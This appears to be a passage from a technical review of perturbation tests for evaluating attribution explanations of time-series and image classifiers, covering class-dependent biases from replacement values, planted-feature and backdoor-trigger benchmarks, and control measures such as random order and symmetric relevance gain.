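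Schlegel and Keim speculate that the network checks whether certain time points fall within a certain range of values. If so, replacement could move some recordings out of that range and others into it, and for those moved into it, the replacement value would act as a class cue. Overfitting may also have contributed. The network was 99% accurate on the training recordings they tested but only 70% accurate on new ones, so its predictions may have depended on small details that almost any replacement would destroy. Schlegel and Keim's result doesn't refute the absent-pattern explanation of Baer and colleagues' scores, because those scores came from different networks tested on new recordings.

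### How the two explanations could come apart

Feeding the networks flat lines at a range of constant values would help decide between the explanations. If single values act as class cues, the networks should predict class 1 for some constants, whereas a network that responds only to a symptom should predict class 0 for every flat line. A series of zeros alone would not be enough, because a network that associates zero with class 0 would also predict class 0.

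A second approach inserts the missing pattern. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a test that takes replacement values from the opposite class. If healthy recordings keep their label under other replacements only because they lack the symptom, inserting parts of a faulty recording should be able to change that label.

However, that test represents the opposite class by an average of its series, which would probably fail on the Ford data. Bagnall and colleagues note that recordings of the same class show little similarity from one moment to the next, so their peaks and troughs would tend to cancel when averaged. Schlegel and Keim averaged many of the recordings point by point and got a result close to zero. Using values from a single real recording instead would preserve the symptom.

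Wafer is less useful for telling the possible causes apart. With zero replacement and InceptionTime, occlusion averages about 0.02 in one class and 0.54 in the other. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) describes the classes as normal and abnormal. About 90% of the training series were normal, so a network that falls back on the class frequencies would keep predicting "normal" when its features weaken. A network that relies on signs of a defect would do the same. Only the two Ford data sets have classes balanced enough to rule out class frequencies as the cause. A follow-up by Baer and colleagues used synthetic data to better control what distinguishes the classes.

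### Should a method lose points for uneven scores?

Baer and colleagues designed the adjusted score to reward methods that do well overall and about equally well in each class. Whether this is fair depends on why a method does better in one class than in another.

Suppose method A averages 0.5 in one class and 0.1 in the other, while method B averages 0.15 in both. A has the higher mean (0.30 against 0.15), but B has the higher adjusted score (0.15 against 0.10). If the scores accurately measured explanation quality, someone who needed reliable explanations for every class might reasonably choose B, but someone who mostly cared about the first class, perhaps because it contains the faulty engines, would be better off with A.

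If the test is insensitive to one class, the adjusted score doesn't help in choosing between explanation methods, because it penalizes them for a low score that the test caused. On FordA with zero replacement, SmoothGrad has the highest adjusted score of the five methods, 0.001, and occlusion comes fourth with −0.001. In the class that responds, occlusion scores 0.41 and SmoothGrad only 0.10. The adjustment discards the result from this class, the only one that separates the methods, and ranks them by differences on the order of 0.001.

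It is also unreasonable to expect equal scores for both classes when one lacks a pattern. An explanation can highlight the rattle in a faulty recording, but a healthy recording has no corresponding part to highlight, so even a perfect method would get different scores for the two classes on this test.

A large penalty is still a useful warning that the mean hides a difference between classes. Baer and colleagues also recommend examining the results for each class separately.

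### More than two classes

With $C$ classes, the penalty averages the differences over all pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\bigr|.$$

If the classes are equally large and $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted score is the average, over all pairs of classes, of the lower class mean in each pair. With two classes there is only one pair, so the score is the lower of the two class means. With more classes, a single unresponsive class affects only the pairs that include it.

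The seven classes of ElectricDevices form 21 pairs. Suppose six classes average 0.4 and one averages 0. The six pairs that include the unresponsive class contribute 0 each, and the other 15 contribute 0.4 each. The adjusted score is 0.29, not far below the class mean of 0.34. With only two classes, averages of 0.4 and 0 would give an adjusted score of 0.

Baer and colleagues found that adjustment generally reduced the scores on ElectricDevices less than on FordA and FordB, and they caution that averaging over class pairs may understate the effects. Even a small reduction could occur when one class averages 0. For occlusion with ResNet and zero replacement, the score falls from 0.271 to 0.226. Six classes averaging 0.316 and one averaging 0 would produce these two figures, although other combinations would too. For InceptionTime, the score falls from 0.269 to 0.162, about what we would see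 if two or three of the seven classes averaged 0 and the rest had equal averages.

Schlegel and Keim saw signs of such gaps on the same data set. Replacing values according to the scores from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its scores from random samples, seemed to change labels in every class except the seventh. Using a gradient-based method's scores instead changed labels in all but the fifth and sixth. The unresponsive classes differed between the two methods, so the network's response to the replacement value can't be the only cause.

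## Checking scores against features placed by the experimenter

Nobody knows exactly which moments of engine noise separate the two classes of FordB, so a low degradation score could come from a poor explanation, from the network's response to the replacement value, or from a class with no pattern to remove. Researchers can narrow this down by building the data themselves. If they add a wave to 60 known points of a random series, those points are a ground-truth feature, and they can check, without replacing any values, whether an explanation gives those points the highest scores. A perturbation test of the same explanation should give a similar result, and any disagreement needs explaining.

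Expert annotations are a poor substitute for features placed by the experimenter, because a network may not use what the experts marked. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumor. It labeled 95% of the pituitary tumors correctly, but the brightest point of its heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 7% of those scans. The heat maps may be wrong, or the network may use other parts of the scan, since earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumor type in this collection from those parts.

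Some "ground truth" also depends on replacement. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) define the true importance of a concept, such as a smile, as the drop in a class's probability when they set that part of the image to zero. Their own explanation method also hides the region and measures the drop, and they acknowledge that this similarity might inflate the method's results. If black patches raised a network's probability for one class, the method and the ground truth could have the same error.

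### A score for location

Baer and colleagues measure how well an explanation locates the ground-truth feature. They pick a threshold and select every time point whose attribution score reaches it. Precision is the share of selected points that belong to the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's points that were selected. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under this curve is the AUC-PR.

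A random ranking gets an area of about $\pi$, the share of the series that the feature occupies. Long features are therefore easier to find by chance, so the researchers rescale the area:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and one worse than random below 0. An area of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.5 if the feature covers 30 of 150 points, but only 0.33 if it covers 60.

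Shanklin and colleagues propose a framework in which every measure of faithfulness must use the model's output for the original input, an altered input or both. The location score uses neither output, so it can show which parts of the input an explanation highlights but not whether the network relies on them.

### Eight data sets with a known feature

In their June 2025 study, Baer and colleagues added one of four features to random noise: a raised level, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave that repeats every 10 points, or a straight slope rising from zero. They made two data sets for each feature. In the first, the classes differ in amplitude, which is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and the feature always lasts 60 points. In the second, the classes differ in duration, which is 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1, and the amplitude is always 2. The feature's position varies at random, so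 the class can't be inferred from it.

Each data set had 1,000 training series and 300 test series, with balanced classes. The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each and explained the predicted class with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. The perturbation test then replaced one point at a time with zero or normally distributed noise, and stopped once it had replaced as many points as the feature contained.

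The location scores were higher for class 1, which has the larger or longer feature, in seven of the eight data sets. The degradation scores were higher for class 0 in six of the eight. The two measures favored the same class for both data sets with raised levels, and averaging the published scores shows that they also did for the pulses of different lengths. They favored opposite classes in the other five data sets.

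Baer and colleagues also checked whether series with better location scores had better degradation scores. The rank correlations, computed within each class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both extremes came from sine waves. The lowest was for class 0 when the classes differed in amplitude, and the highest was for class 1 when the classes differed in length.

A class cue that pushed every series in a class in the same direction would explain a difference between classes, but not these weak correlations. It could raise or lower the scores of the whole class while largely preserving their order, so something else must have varied from series to series.

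### The same waves, two different networks

The sine waves of different amplitudes show the reversal clearly. These are the average scores, with zero as the replacement value:

| Network and method | Location, class 0 | Location, class 1 | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, plain gradients | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| ResNet, integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
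| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| InceptionTime, plain gradients | 0.139 | 0.573 | 0.371 | 0.453 |
| InceptionTime, integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

For integrated gradients on the ResNet, the location scores before rescaling correspond to areas of about 0.50 for class 0 and 0.56 for class 1, compared with 0.40 for a random ranking. The method found the wave slightly better than chance in both classes, and somewhat better in class 1 than in class 0. But a researcher who looked only at the degradation scores would conclude that the explanations were excellent for class 0 and worthless for class 1. The degradation scores with noise as the replacement, 0.551 for class 0 and −0.072 for class 1, would lead to the same conclusion.

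Plain gradients show the same reversal on the ResNet. They are computed without a replacement value, so the reversal can't depend on using one in the explanation. It must come from the perturbation test, the way the network uses the wave, or both.

The two networks also differ in which class gets the higher scores. In all six data sets of pulses, waves and slopes, the ResNet's degradation scores, averaged over methods and replacements, were higher for class 0, while InceptionTime's were higher for class 1 in four of the six. Baer and colleagues averaged over both networks in their main comparison, which hides this difference. It is largest for slopes of different amplitudes, with integrated gradients as the method and zeros as the replacement. There the ResNet scored 0.446 for class 0 and 0.051 for class 1, and InceptionTime scored −0.011 and 0.718.

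Both networks learned from the same series, so the data alone don't determine which class responds to zero. One network may have learned an association in the series between zero and a class while the other didn't, or the responses may be accidents of training.

The absent-pattern explanation for the Ford recordings fits only some of these results. Class 1 has a steeper version of the slope in class 0, so removing parts of the slope should make a class 1 series look more like class 0. InceptionTime's scores for slopes are consistent with this, but the ResNet's show the opposite.

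A class cue explains the ResNet's sine-wave scores slightly better, though the results with noise count against it. If each series is standardized separately, the larger wave in class 1 shrinks the rest of the series, making values near zero about 5% more common than in class 0. Zeros would then push predictions toward class 1 and leave mainly class 0 responsive, as in the ResNet's scores. But the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is higher than that of the standardized background in either class (0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1) and closer to class 0's. If the ResNet judged series by how much their background varied, noise should have reversed the result, but it did not.

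### Why the disagreement doesn't identify a learned cue

Baer and colleagues argue that the class differences don't come from classifiers biased toward one class, because all but one of the 16 networks were at least 90% accurate. But they measured accuracy on intact series, and a classifier can be accurate on those and still respond strongly to series with replaced values. In the three-feature model, for example, the cue had no effect on inputs without zeros.

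The exception, InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitudes, was biased toward one class even on intact series. Its accuracy was 72.3% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, was 0.700. With 150 test series per class, these figures are consistent with a network that labels all the series of one class correctly but only 67 of the other. The study computes scores for the predicted class but groups them by the true class, so for this network, more than half of one class's scores concern the probability of the other class.

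In the length data sets, the test also runs longer for one class than the other. It replaces 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1, and DS averages over all the steps. Suppose the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves grows by 0.01 with every replaced point in both classes. The average gap is then 0.155 after 30 points and 0.305 after 60, so class 1 scores almost twice as high only because its test ran longer. The gap could also shrink in later steps, so it isn't certain which class the longer test favors. The difference in test length can't explain the whole reversal, because the reversal also occurred in three of the four amplitude data sets, where both classes had the same number of steps.

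Baer and colleagues point out that a network may use only part of the feature. To recognize a raised level, for example, it may need only the points where the level changes. They suspect this is why both measures gave low scores for levels.

The effect on the location score can be large. If a network uses only 6 of a feature's 60 points, an explanation that correctly ranks those 6 first and orders the other 144 at random has an AUC-PR′ of about 0.19, although it is as good as it could be. Integrated gradients scored close to this on the ResNet's sine waves. Low location scores could therefore mean that the explanations were poor or that the network used little of the wave. For the same reason, the higher scores for class 1 don't establish Baer and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations were better there.

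The study shows that the two measures can diverge even in very simple data. The researchers never varied the learned response to the replacement value, so the study can't show whether that response caused the divergence.

### Other data with planted features

A different planted data set produced better agreement. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was either filled or empty, which made six classes. All six used the same distribution of backgrounds, so a network couldn't use the background to tell them apart. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and compared each heat map with the pixels of the shape.

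They then asked which tests best predicted this match. ROAD averages the gap between the LeRF and MoRF probabilities, much like DS, but fills in pixels from their surroundings. It did much better than Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted parts of the image and darkens the rest. ARCC did best, combining ROAD with measures of how compact and stable the heat map is.

This is compatible with the weak correlations in the time series. Ten methods probably differ more in quality than one method's explanations of similar series, and larger differences are easier to detect. The replacement was also different. Domeniconi and colleagues don't compare the classes, so a class-dependent effect could still exist. They take their networks' accuracy of about 99% as evidence that the whole shape drives the decision, but a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner.

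The choice of planted data also affects how good a method looks. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built four sets of time series in which only the segments that define the class count as correct, and added distracting patterns to some of them. Integrated gradients had an AUC-PR of 0.734 on one set and 0.256 on another. Baer and colleagues rescale scores using the feature's share of the series. If we rescale these two in the same way, using the scores of a random ranking, they become about 0.56 and 0.07. Plain gradients did worse than random on the second set.

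### Planting a trigger in the network

None of these studies shows whether the network uses the planted feature. A backdoor makes it much more likely that the network will use the feature. Like an attacker, the researcher stamps a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. The network learns to predict the target class for images with the trigger and to classify other images normally.

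Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used visible triggers to test whether explanation methods could find them. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that this earlier benchmark doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Their own benchmark, BackX, pairs every triggered image with the clean original. With $\tilde{x}$ for the triggered image, $x$ for the clean one and $S$ for a mask that is 1 at the highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere, the test image is

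$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The test thus takes the highest-ranked pixels from the clean image. If the explanation found the trigger, the trigger disappears and the prediction should return to normal.

Replacing pixels in the image containing the trigger with those from the original leaves no blank areas. If the trigger occupies a fixed region, the two images are identical everywhere else, so restoring a pixel outside that region has no effect, whereas a black patch on healthy brain tissue could change a diagnosis.

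Yang and colleagues also argue that the restored pixels add no information about the target class, because they come from an image of another class. They do add information about the true class, since the trigger had partly covered the object. To allow for this, the benchmark measures changes between two known endpoints. For the target class, whose logit is $f_{\tilde{y}}$, the fraction of the trigger's effect that remains is

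$$\frac{f_{\tilde{y}}(\hat{x}) - f_{\tilde{y}}(x)}{f_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x}) - f_{\tilde{y}}(x)}.$$

If the target logit is 2 for the clean image, 12 with the trigger and 4 after restoration, 20% of the trigger's effect remains. The network saw both clean and triggered images in training, whereas an ordinary perturbation test moves toward an input made entirely of replacement values, which the network may never have seen.

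A second formula measures how far the true class's logit has recovered. It detects explanations that disrupt the network, lowering the target class without restoring the true one. All nine methods that Yang and colleagues tested were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true class.

An image with half of the trigger restored may still be unusual, and Yang and colleagues concede that they can't remove this effect entirely. They argue that it is small because the test image always lies between the clean and triggered versions. They make a similar argument, without measuring the effect, about information that the shape of the mask might leak. Their simplest measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-ranked. It avoids both problems because it needs no altered image, but it can't show how the network responds when the trigger is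 removed.

Triggers also have to be hard to remove by accident. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of one experiment with invisible triggers because even random explanations easily restored the original predictions. A method could score well on such a trigger without finding it.

### What a trigger can't tell us about ordinary networks

BackX tests whether a method can find a trigger, a single strong cue that can override the rest of the image. Most networks combine many weaker features, which a method that finds the trigger may still miss. Gradient-based methods generally did best in the benchmark, and methods based on integration were more stable across data sets, but that ranking might not hold for a tumor classifier. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, partly because they take a lot of computation, so the benchmark doesn't cover the methods that most directly depend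 on replacement values.

An ordinary input has no clean counterpart either. Nobody can restore a scan's pixels to what they would have been without the tumor. BackX has clean counterparts because the researchers added the triggers themselves.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations in terms of training data rather than input features. It stamps a small black-and-white grid on 1% of the training images as a trigger, then checks whether a method can identify the training examples from which the network learned this trigger.

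A trigger is a class cue that researchers install on purpose. Yang and colleagues use it as the feature that explanations should highlight. Researchers could study the bias in perturbation tests by installing the replacement value itself as the cue.

### The missing experiment

Neither Baer and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained networks that differ only in whether the replacement value is correlated with a class. The synthetic series with slopes of different amplitudes would be a good place to start. The ResNet was 92% accurate on them, compared with 99.7% on the sine waves, where learning a second cue could barely improve accuracy.

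After standardizing the training series, the researchers would set 30 randomly chosen points to zero in half of them. Scattered zeros are better than one flat stretch because the perturbation test also inserts them at scattered points. Three groups of networks would see these zeros in different proportions:

| Networks | Class 0 series with zeros | Class 1 series with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
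| Zeros favor class 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Zeros favor class 1 | 10% | 90% |

All three groups train on the same number of zeros, which keeps familiarity with zeros constant and varies only the association. Matched networks should start from the same weights and receive the underlying series in the same order. Since the ResNet and InceptionTime often disagreed, the experiment should include both, with several random seeds for each.

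The experiment would then use the same test series and the same three rankings for every network. One ranking puts the slope's points first, one is random, and one is computed with plain gradients on a neutral network. The test would replace the same number of points in both classes. Because the rankings are identical, a difference in scores between the groups can't come from different explanations.

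In the second group, a series with zeros is nine times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1, a log-odds of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A series without zeros is nine times as likely to belong to class 1, so a network that has fully learned the association is biased toward class 1 before the test begins. The researchers should therefore compare series that start with similar probabilities in all three groups, and report log-odds as well as probabilities.

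The same ranking may also be more accurate for one network than for another, since a network that uses the zeros might rely less on the slope. With synthetic data, unlike with scans, the researchers can regenerate each test series with the same noise but the other class's slope, much as BackX returns to the clean image. They can then use the change in log-odds to measure how strongly each network relies on the slope, without inserting any zeros.

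The researchers should compare the mean DS for class 1 minus the mean DS for class 0 across the three groups. In the three-feature model, this difference was 0.43 when zeros favored class 0, 0 without a cue and −0.43 when zeros favored class 1. If trained networks shift in the same way, a learned association is enough to produce class-dependent effects. If all three groups show the same difference, something else causes the effects, perhaps the slope. A very strong cue could push both classes' scores toward zero and hide the effect, so the researchers should also try a weaker association, such as 60% and 40%. Repeating the test with noise instead of zeros would be a further check, because the three groups should then differ much less.

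## Tests on the trained model that separate its bias from the quality of the explanation

Most people who need to judge an explanation have a finished classifier and can't train matched networks. If the explanation gets a low degradation score, they need to know whether the cause is a poor explanation or the classifier's response to the replacement value. Several tests can help them find out without changing the classifier.

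### Predictions for an all-replacement input

The simplest test needs no explanation. The researcher sets every feature to the replacement value, runs the classifier and reads the class probabilities.

Picard and colleagues argue that an image containing only the replacement value should get nearly equal logits for every class. They ran eight common replacement values through a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet and recorded the five most probable classes for each. They report confident predictions for most of the eight values in the main text, but for "some" in the appendix. Either way, areas that look empty to a person can still give the network evidence for a class.

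It is useful to compare the model's output with the class frequencies in the training data as well as with equal probabilities. A network trained on data in which 90% of the examples belong to class 1 may fall back on a probability of 0.9 for that class when its features weaken. It would then fail Picard and colleagues' test without having learned anything about the replacement value. If the output matches the class frequencies, the network is probably giving a default answer, although a default of 0.9 still makes a perturbation test one-sided.

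If the replacement is random noise, the researcher should test many inputs made entirely of noise and look at each prediction, because an average of 0.5 could come from a network that confidently predicts "tumor" for half of them and "healthy" for the other half.

A network can make a confident prediction without having a class cue. For an input of zeros, the three-feature model with $b = -1$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.047, and the engine model gives a fault the same probability, but only the three-feature model responds to zeros. Trying other constants can distinguish the two models, as with the flat lines proposed for the Ford networks.

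A neutral prediction on an entirely black image doesn't rule out bias, because the network could still mislabel a half-blackened photograph. The black image has no internal edges, whereas the photograph has edges that can make it look like a crossword puzzle. The researcher therefore also needs to test partly blanked inputs.

### Class frequencies before and after blanking

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by blanking each feature independently with a fixed probability and counting the predicted labels. If $q_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ is the share after blanking, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

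$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'_c \ln\frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 intact scans "tumor" and 40 "healthy". The table shows three possible results of blacking out parts of the scans.

| Labels that change | Tumor / healthy after blanking | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 from tumor to healthy | 30 / 70 | 0.18 |
| 30 from healthy to tumor | 90 / 10 | 0.23 |
| 30 in each direction | 60 / 40 | 0 |

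The measure gives the size of the shift but not its direction, so the researcher should report the shares too. The measure is also zero in the last row, even though 60 of the 100 labels changed. With many classes, it can also be infinite, because the formula divides by zero if one blanked photograph gets the label "crossword puzzle" and no intact photograph in the sample does.

A more basic objection is that some of the shift may be legitimate, because a scan should look healthier when its tumor is hidden. Suppose each tumor fits inside one patch and half of all patches turn black. The tumor then disappears from about 30 of the 60 tumor scans, and a perfect classifier would label those 30 "healthy". Without any bias, it would score 0.18, the same as in the first row.

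Hiding a tumor can only explain a shift toward "healthy", so a shift toward "tumor" must have another cause. Researchers can also test for bias by leaving the tumor visible. When Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches intact, predictions still shifted toward "healthy". Masks drawn around each tumor would be more precise, though a network may also use legitimate evidence from the surrounding tissue.

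A better comparison is to blank the same positions with two replacement values, such as black and white. Both hide the same tissue, so the change in predictions caused by losing that tissue should be the same. If the classifier labels 30% of the scans "tumor" with black patches and 45% with white ones, the missing tissue can't explain the 15-point difference. The comparison works only if the replacements contain nothing from the original image. Blurring, for example, may leave part of the tumor recognizable.

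Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with different amounts of the input blanked out, including the amounts that the perturbation test will use. These results don't measure an explanation's quality, because the procedure doesn't use an explanation.

### Random order and reversed order

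To judge an explanation, the researcher needs to know how replacing the same number of pixels in random order affects the classifier's output. The researcher can measure this by running the perturbation test in many random orders and averaging the curves. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a comparison of popular attribution methods for this reason. It argues that the output falls both because pixels lose information and because isolated altered pixels make the image unfamiliar to the classifier.

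Replacing the least relevant features first (LeRF order) is another control. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, show that the usual test can mislead on time series if it considers only the features ranked as relevant. A replacement that disrupts the classifier wherever it is applied would make almost any ranking look good. Simic and colleagues propose the Perturbation Effect Size to complement existing measures. Baer and colleagues describe the paper's metric as a degradation score with cubic weights, which emphasize how early the LeRF curve separates from the most-relevant-first (MoRF) curve.

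Giving the early steps more weight reduces the effect of a class cue but doesn't remove it. In the three-feature model with $b = -1$, the gap between the curves for input A is 0.61 at both steps. For input B, it is 0.25 at the first step and 0.11 at the second. Even with all the weight on the first step, the same correct ranking would score 0.61 for A and 0.25 for B.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, use both controls. Let $A_{\text{MoRF}}$, $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ and $A_{\text{random}}$ be the average class probability over all steps in each order. Their relevance gains measure the improvement over random order:

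$$\mathrm{MRG} = A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{random}}.$$

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is their sum, $A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$. The random curve cancels out, so SRG measures the same gap between the two orders as DS.

One-sided tests can be uninformative because the average probability under random replacement limits the possible gain in each order. If random replacement lowers that average to 0.1, even a perfect explanation can gain at most 0.1 in MoRF order, but up to 0.9 in LeRF order. If the random average is 0.9, the limits are reversed. Blücher and colleagues found that as the random average rose, the differences between explanation methods grew in MoRF order (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in LeRF order (−0.92).

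One study ranked several attribution methods in 40 versions of the test, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The versions combined five ways of filling in missing regions, four region sizes and two ResNet-50 networks with different training. Removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23. Symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which combines the two orders, produced only 7, and these differed only in the order of neighboring, low-ranked methods.

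Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50V2. They found that its rankings were as unstable as those from one-sided tests, and suggest that the earlier study had not included replacement values that remove a lot of information. The number of methods could also matter, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, and two methods with nearly equal scores may swap for trivial reasons. The rankings alone don't show how large the differences in score were.

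SRG doesn't correct for a class cue. The table applies the controls to the three-feature model and the same correct ranking as before.

| Cue and input | Random | MoRF | LeRF | MRG | LRG | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$, A or B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| $b = -1$, A | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| $b = -1$, B | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

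The best ranking for B reaches an SRG of only 0.18, below the theoretical limit of 1 that Blücher and colleagues give for every replacement. The cue is easier to see in the random column, which a researcher who reports only SRG would leave out. The average there is 0.50 for A and 0.91 for B, although no explanation was involved.

The random curve is also more informative if the researcher records two probabilities at each step, one for the original class and one for whichever class is currently most probable. Blücher and colleagues point out that the original class's probability usually keeps falling, while the highest probability may rise again if the network starts to recognize something else in the altered image. For example, if the probability of "duck" falls to 0.05 while that of "checkerboard" rises to 0.7, the network is recognizing something new as well as losing information. This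 comparison is less useful with two classes, because one probability has to rise when the other falls.

An explanation is probably poor if its MoRF and LeRF curves both stay close to the random curve while another ranking's curves separate clearly from it on the same inputs. The second ranking is needed because every ranking may match random order when the test isn't working, as happened with blacked-out patches and the standard ResNet. If the data contain a planted feature, as in Baer and colleagues' synthetic series, a ranking that puts that feature first is a natural comparison.

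Random order can be an unfair control for images because it scatters the blanked patches, whereas most explanations highlight connected areas. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that scattered black squares reduced accuracy more than removing the most salient squares first. An explanation could therefore do worse than random in MoRF order because its patches form a less disruptive pattern. Using another image's heat map as the control would keep a realistic shape while breaking its connection to the content of the image being tested.

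Adding the LeRF curve provides a control, but it also gives more weight to the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The insertion test follows this curve backward, starting with an all-replacement image and restoring the highest-ranked features first. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the MoRF score came from images closer to the training data.

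### Scores for each class

Reporting scores by class requires no new model runs. The researcher should report the random, MoRF and LeRF curves for each class as well as the scores, because only the curves show whether a DS near zero comes from two high curves or two low ones.

A difference between classes can have causes other than a class cue. The explanations may be worse for one class, or one class may lack a pattern that replacement could destroy. In the engine example, randomly replacing half the recording lowers the predicted probability of a fault from 0.95 to about 0.5 for a faulty engine, but doesn't change the prediction for a healthy one. The random curves therefore differ by class, as they did for A and B.

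A classifier can also treat the replacement value as a cue even when two classes have equal scores. If black patches move every photograph toward "carton", the probability of the correct class may fall at the same rate for photographs of dogs and cats. Comparing the two classes would then miss the shift, which would be obvious from the predicted labels.

Mean scores for small classes are noisy. If scores within a class have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 20 inputs has a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 from the mean of a much larger class could easily be due to chance.

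### Several replacement values

Baer and colleagues advise using several replacements, including ones that target different classes. The all-replacement test can help choose them. If the model labels a series of −1s "normal" and a series of 1s "abnormal", the researcher can run the perturbation test with both constants while keeping the explanations fixed.

If the higher-scoring class changes when the replacement value favors a different class, as it does in the three-feature model, the replacement value is probably acting as a class cue. If the same class scores near zero under every replacement, as class 0 did on FordB, the cause is more likely a missing pattern or a default answer. But the chosen values may all favor the same class, so the scores should be reported with the model's results on fully replaced inputs.

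In the three-feature model, averaging scores over two equally strong replacement values that favor opposite classes gives both A and B a score of 0.40. This is still below the 0.45 that the ranking would get without a cue. If one value had a stronger effect than the other, the two classes' average scores would also differ.

In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (2025), Šimić, Veas and Sabol, who had earlier developed the Perturbation Effect Size, examine how the choice of replacement affects the evaluation of time series explanations. They propose using a diverse set of replacement methods rather than a single one.

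The researcher also has to record which replacement value the explanation method used. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several ways of filling in missing regions, then graded them with a test that filled regions in from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values that used the same filling as the test scored 0.47, and those that used the average color scored 0.40. The best method that wasn't based on replacement scored 0.35, so Shapley values led even when their filling didn't match the test's. But if two methods were closer, a difference of 0.07 could determine which one scored higher.

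Blücher and colleagues note that anyone free to choose the test's settings could pick ones that favor a particular method. Choosing the replacement values before looking at any scores, and reporting the results for all of them, would make this harder.

### Splitting a response into parts

A newer approach looks at how a response develops as the classifier receives more of the input. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, compares two inputs, $x^+$ and $x^-$, that differ in one respect, such as the background of a photograph. Both start from the same uninformative image, and the method gradually reveals them in parallel. At each stage $t$ it records the difference in the model's output,

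$$r(t) = q(x^+(t)) - q(x^-(t)),$$

where $q$ is the probability or logit of interest. The difference between the fully revealed inputs, $d = r(1)$, determines how the method classifies the earlier responses:

- If $d$ is at least as large as a chosen threshold in absolute value, responses with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence.
- In that case, responses with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
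- If $d$ is below the threshold, all responses count as fragility.

Suppose the differences at four stages are −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Because the last difference is positive, positive differences count as evidence and negative ones as contradiction. Averaged over the stages, evidence is 0.25 and contradiction is 0.05, which add up to the average absolute response of 0.30. If the differences were instead 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.01, with a threshold of 0.02, the entire average of about 0.23 would count as fragility, because the network responded to the change while the images were incomplete but its response fell below the threshold once they were complete.

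DECAF was tested on 72 image classifiers, using photographs with the same object on different backgrounds. Separate measurements established whether a classifier relied on the background, switched to the class associated with the new background, or was sensitive only when the image was corrupted. Among cases with almost equal total responses, the largest DECAF component matched an observed behavior 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

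The study also revealed the same pairs in two ways, by gradually sharpening the whole image and by uncovering it region by region. The total response was about 1.8 times as large with the second method. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Most of the increase came from how the method revealed the images, but a researcher who saw only the total might have concluded that the networks relied more on the background.

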